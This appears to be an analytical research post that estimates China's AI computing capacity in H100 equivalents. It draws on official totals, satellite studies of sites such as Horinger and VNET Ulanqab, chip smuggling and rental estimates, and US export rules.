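The highest estimate, 15%, comes from the catalogue of AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues compiled in early 2025. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) presents it as China's share of global AI computing, although the catalogue covered at most a fifth of the world's capacity. The figure was probably too high even then, and one likely cause is that the catalogue missed nearly all of Google's TPUs. The world had nearly 7 million H100e running in March 2025, and 15% of that is about 1 million, almost as much as Chinese companies had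 legally bought by the end of the year. Tao also cites the research organization RAND, which thinks the American lead in high-performance clusters could be tenfold. With an American share of about 70%, that would put China at 7%.

### Converting the official total

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes a national total for "intelligent computing", its term for AI computing. *2025中国算力大会* (Huanqiu, 2025) gives the total as 788 exaflops at the end of June 2025, where one exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) reports that the total rose 177% to 2,185 exaflops a year later, and specifies that the ministry counts 16-bit operations.

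H100e is based on 8-bit operations, and the H100 does 16-bit arithmetic half as fast:

H100 speed at 16 bits = 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 2 ≈ 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

China's total = 2,185 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.99 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.2 million H100e

Dividing by the H100's 8-bit speed would mix two formats and give only 1.1 million H100 equivalents. The same conversion works for the total at the end of 2025, which *我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026) gives as 1.59 million petaflops, or 1,590 exaflops.

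| Date | Official total (exaflops, 16-bit) | H100e | Running worldwide (H100e) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million | about 10 million | 8% |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million | about 16 million | 10% |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million | about 26 million | 9% |

The world figures for June are interpolated from Epoch AI's estimates for other dates, so the differences between rows mean little. China's official total has grown about as fast as the world's capacity.

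The ministry doesn't say which chips it counts. If it used chip makers' "sparse" speeds, which are twice the dense ones, the true total would be 1.1 million H100e and the share about 4%. Old chips such as Nvidia's V100 could also inflate the figure. The V100 has no 8-bit mode in its AI circuits, so this conversion counts it as twice as many H100e as Epoch AI's method would.

The total also includes many small facilities. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports 284 data centers with a combined 65.5 exaflops of AI computing. If that is also a 16-bit figure, they average about 230 H100e each. Epoch AI's sales data should include recent chips at such facilities, but its site database would not list the facilities themselves.

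A second agency, the National Data Bureau, has a slightly higher figure of 2,450 exaflops for July 2026, also at 16 bits, according to 0dev's *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*. 0dev is an obscure website and a weak source, but one more month of growth at the ministry's rate would account for most of the difference.

China aims to have 9,800 exaflops of computing capacity by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). This is about 9.9 million H100e, just over a quarter of the capacity now running worldwide. To reach the target, China's capacity would have to grow about 40% a year, far slower than the recent rate both in China and worldwide.

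### Official counts of centers

China's counts of data centers are less useful than its capacity totals. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the country had 633 large data centers and 60 "intelligent computing centers" in 2023. A national monitoring platform covered 1,129 computing facilities by the end of 2025, according to *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (Global Times, 2026). Most of these sites were probably not meant to serve a frontier model to large numbers of people. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), a state research institute, considers centers with hundreds of petaflops (100 petaflops is only about 100 H100e) adequate for inference and for training small models.

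The most relevant official count is of facilities with at least 10,000 AI chips. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (古 and 杨, 2026) reports that China had 52 of them at the end of June 2026. The number at the end of 2025 was 42, but that count was of "clusters", which may be a different unit.

Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, so a facility needs 13,000 of them to reach the service-scale cut-off. A facility with H20s needs about 67,000. Some of the 52 are therefore below the cut-off.

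The same problem affects plans for bigger clusters. The ministry wants some with 100,000 or more chips by 2030, and the computer maker Sugon presented one at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls it the first such cluster made in China. The presentation is not evidence that 100,000 chips are running anywhere. Even 100,000 Ascend 910Cs would provide only 76,000 H100e, too few for a very large site.

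### Horinger

Huawei's campus in Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is the Chinese site with the most detailed public estimate. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of its three zones. All three have nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the north zone have so little cooling equipment that they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Cottier and Bye excluded that zone and estimated that the cooling at four finished buildings in the other two zones could support 286 megawatts of IT power.

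Two adjustments reduce this to the 170 megawatts now running. Only about 76% of the racks in the wider Horinger development zone are occupied, and applying that rate to the four buildings gives about 216 megawatts. The second adjustment excludes one building that was not yet operating. At the other three, blurred colors in the images showed that cooling fans were turning.

Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips fill the racks. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger could therefore already be a very large site or have less than half the capacity of one.

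That was about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 when Epoch AI published the estimate in early November. Colossus 2 has grown since, and the share is now 5.5%. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI expects the fourth building to open around December 22 and bring the site's capacity to 104,000 H100e. A fifth, with Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, would raise the total to 141,000 in early 2028.

Local statistics provide a loose check. 廉 (2026) gives Hohhot's total computing capacity as 125,000 petaflops, 96% of it for AI. If that figure is for 16-bit computation, the AI share would equal about 121,000 H100e. That is enough to cover Horinger and several other data centers, but the city total could also include planned or half-empty buildings.

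### Ulanqab and Z.AI: what is running and what is planned

Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, has attracted data centers with its cheap renewable electricity and cool climate (Chen, *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*). By the end of 2025 it had 84 data center projects totaling over 500 billion yuan ($74 billion) in investment. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) names Alibaba, Huawei, Apple and DeepSeek among the companies that have built there.

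Most of that investment can't be in operation yet. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of one operating site in Ulanqab at $8.4 billion for 123,000 H100e. At the same cost per H100e, $74 billion would buy about 1.1 million H100e, as much as all Chinese companies had legally bought by the end of 2025.

The operating site belongs to the data center company VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) counts four working buildings with 221 megawatts of IT power, and projects nine buildings with 700 megawatts and 388,000 H100e by September 2027. VNET's campus is the only Chinese site that Epoch AI estimates to be clearly above 100,000 H100e, but the evidence is thinner than for Horinger. Epoch AI assumed that each building opened three months after construction finished, and its naming of ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips is speculative.

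Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found that only Huawei's site in Wuhu and a VNET site were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI has since cut its estimate for the Wuhu site to 53,000 H100e, which leaves only the VNET site.

In July 2026, Bloomberg linked a site of about 1 gigawatt to the Chinese AI lab Z.AI. A gigawatt of Ascend 910Cs would be roughly 500,000 H100e, four times VNET's current capacity. Epoch AI would probably have noticed a working site of that size in its search, so the gigawatt is best treated as planned capacity.

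### Less computing from the same power

Chinese sites get much less 8-bit arithmetic from a megawatt than the newest American ones.

| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| VNET Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
| Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
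| Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 |

Horinger has 170 megawatts for 113,000 chips, or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. An H100 needs about the same power and does a third more arithmetic than a 910C. Nvidia's later chips have a wider lead, partly because their transistors are packed more densely. US controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China. As a result, the best process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, achieves about half the transistor density of the Taiwanese process Nvidia uses for Rubin, according to Epoch AI.

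Zhangbei's figure, by contrast, is low because Nvidia slowed the H20 to satisfy US export rules. Globaia lists 213,211 H20s at the site, which works out to about 0.8 kilowatts each. That is over half the power an H100 needs, but an H20 does only 15% as much arithmetic. The evidence in Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) is also less certain for the site's three newest buildings. An image from December 2025 showed snow in some of the cooling fans, which suggests that those units were off. Epoch AI assumed that the buildings opened in January.

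Zhangbei's H100e figure understates its capacity to run a trained model. Each of its H20s has at least 96 gigabytes of fast memory, more than an H100, and 24 of them could hold a copy of Kimi K3. The site could therefore hold nearly 9,000 copies, compared with about 1,600 at a site whose B300s total the same H100e. Each copy would be slow mainly when processing long inputs.

Epoch AI thinks that H100 equivalents (H100e) probably overstate the real performance of Huawei's chips relative to Nvidia's, because Huawei's software is much less mature. Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, more than five times as many as Nvidia's NVL72, across 16 racks.

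### Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad

Smuggling is the largest gap in the sales estimate. Epoch AI estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. It already counts these chips in the world total, so assigning them to Chinese owners would have raised China's share at the end of 2025 from just over 5% to between 7% and 13%. Today the world total is larger, and they would add 1 to 4 percentage points. Parekh, citing The Information, writes that a US crackdown about a year ago made renting chips abroad more popular than smuggling them.

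Smuggled chips could also explain why the official total is higher than the sales estimate. At the end of 2025 the difference was about 500,000 H100e, well within the estimated range for smuggled chips. Older chips and Chinese chips that Epoch AI doesn't track could also explain it, and the ministry has published nothing that would show which explanation is right.

Chinese companies also use chips that they rent abroad and do not own. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Авдеев, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post estimate that they would rent the equivalent of 1 million H100s abroad in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 3% of current world capacity, so Chinese companies may use considerably more computing than they own. Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia capacity this way, and Parekh reports that the rented capacity was vital in training Kimi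 K3.

That forecast predates a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), issued in November to stop companies from getting around chip export limits by using data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's two main requirements, which took effect on November 19. Advanced chips need a license if they are for data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China. Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a license, with an exception for American companies.

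Existing data centers have 90 days to get a license, according to Parekh, so most of the effect should come after mid-February 2027. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. If the United States refuses most licenses, Chinese companies could lose access to many of the 1 million H100e, including capacity at sites such as DayOne's in Johor. The chips would stay where they are, and their owners could rent them to someone else.

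### Nvidia's exports, new domestic chips and idle centers

Nvidia has stopped selling its licensed chips to China. The US government eased its policy on the H200 in January 2026, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $25,000 to $35,000 per H200, those sales would equal 70,000 to 100,000 H100e, or less than 0.3% of the world total.

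Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, did not say why the company had halted AI chip shipments to China or whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia left Chinese data center revenue out of its next forecast. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, has since returned as chief executive. However, *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) describes growing political pressure against the trade in both the US and China.

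A reversal could matter far more than the sales so far. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers the United States exporting 3 million H200s in a year. China could not produce that much computing capacity itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Adding those chips to today's world total would raise China's share by about 7 percentage points.

Chinese chip designers other than Huawei have begun to supply large clusters. Quartz (2026) reports that Alibaba and China Telecom opened a data center in Shaoguan, Guangdong, with 10,000 of Alibaba's own Zhenwu chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. If each of these 60,000 chips is half as fast as an H100, they add only 30,000 H100e. China would need about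 700,000 such chips running to raise its share by one percentage point.

Idle centers still count toward the capacity that could run a model. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology found that use varies widely, and singled out centers led by local governments or state-owned companies. No national figure for idle chips exists. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives an "overall utilization rate" of 71.4%, but the Chinese term refers to the share of racks with equipment in them, whether or not that equipment is running.

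| Gap | Size (H100e) | Effect on China's share of today's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 0.3 to 1.6 million | Adds 1 to 4 points |
| Chips rented abroad | about 1 million | Adds 3 points to use, none to ownership |
| Domestic chips other than Huawei's | unknown | Probably adds less than 1 point |
| Licensed Nvidia sales, August to October 2026 | 70,000 to 100,000 | Adds up to 0.3 points |
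| Idle centers, if 30% of purchased chips are idle | 0.5 million | Takes 1.4 points from use, none from ownership |

China's share of ownership is 5% based on sales, but smuggled chips and other domestic chips could raise it to about 10%. The official total for June falls within this range.

### How many sites, and whose

The number of service-scale sites in China follows from its total capacity and an assumption about how that capacity is divided. Suppose that Chinese sites have between 1,000 and 150,000 H100e, and that sites ten times as large are a tenth as common, the same rule as for unlisted sites worldwide. With the official 2.2 million H100e:

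sites above size s = K × (1/s − 1/150,000)

K = 2.2 million ÷ ln(150) ≈ 440,000

This gives about 41 sites with at least 10,000 H100e, roughly a tenth of the world's 400 or so service-scale sites, and one or two with at least 100,000. The number of service-scale sites would fall to about 32 if China had 1.7 million H100e, the estimate based on sales, and rise to about 61 if it had 3.3 million, which includes the highest estimate of smuggled chips. The count of 52 facilities with 10,000 chips is consistent with this range, but many of them may use slow chips, which is a reason to extend the range down to 25.

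Huawei's sales limit how many very large sites China can fill with Huawei chips. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026. VNET's site and Horinger would use about 267,000 of them. The other 640,000 amount to 486,000 H100e, enough for at most four more very large sites even if all of them went to such sites. VNET's site is the most likely to qualify as very large now, and Horinger should qualify within weeks. Smuggled Nvidia chips could supply another, but buyers of smuggled chips have good reason not to put 100,000 H100e in one place.

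Huawei is the most clearly identified large owner, with sites at Horinger and Wuhu. Alibaba owns the chips at Zhangbei and also has data centers in Ulanqab. ByteDance rents a great deal of capacity abroad, and may be the largest Chinese user if it also occupies VNET's site. Tencent has one of the largest Chinese clouds, but none of its sites in the public record has a comparable chip estimate.

The working capacity of the state-owned telephone companies is harder to estimate. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that China Mobile has more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centers under contract. At Horinger's 480 H100e per megawatt, 7 gigawatts of working chips would be about 3.4 million H100e, or 1.5 times the official national total in June. Most of China Mobile's contracted capacity must therefore be unbuilt, empty or meant for other equipment.
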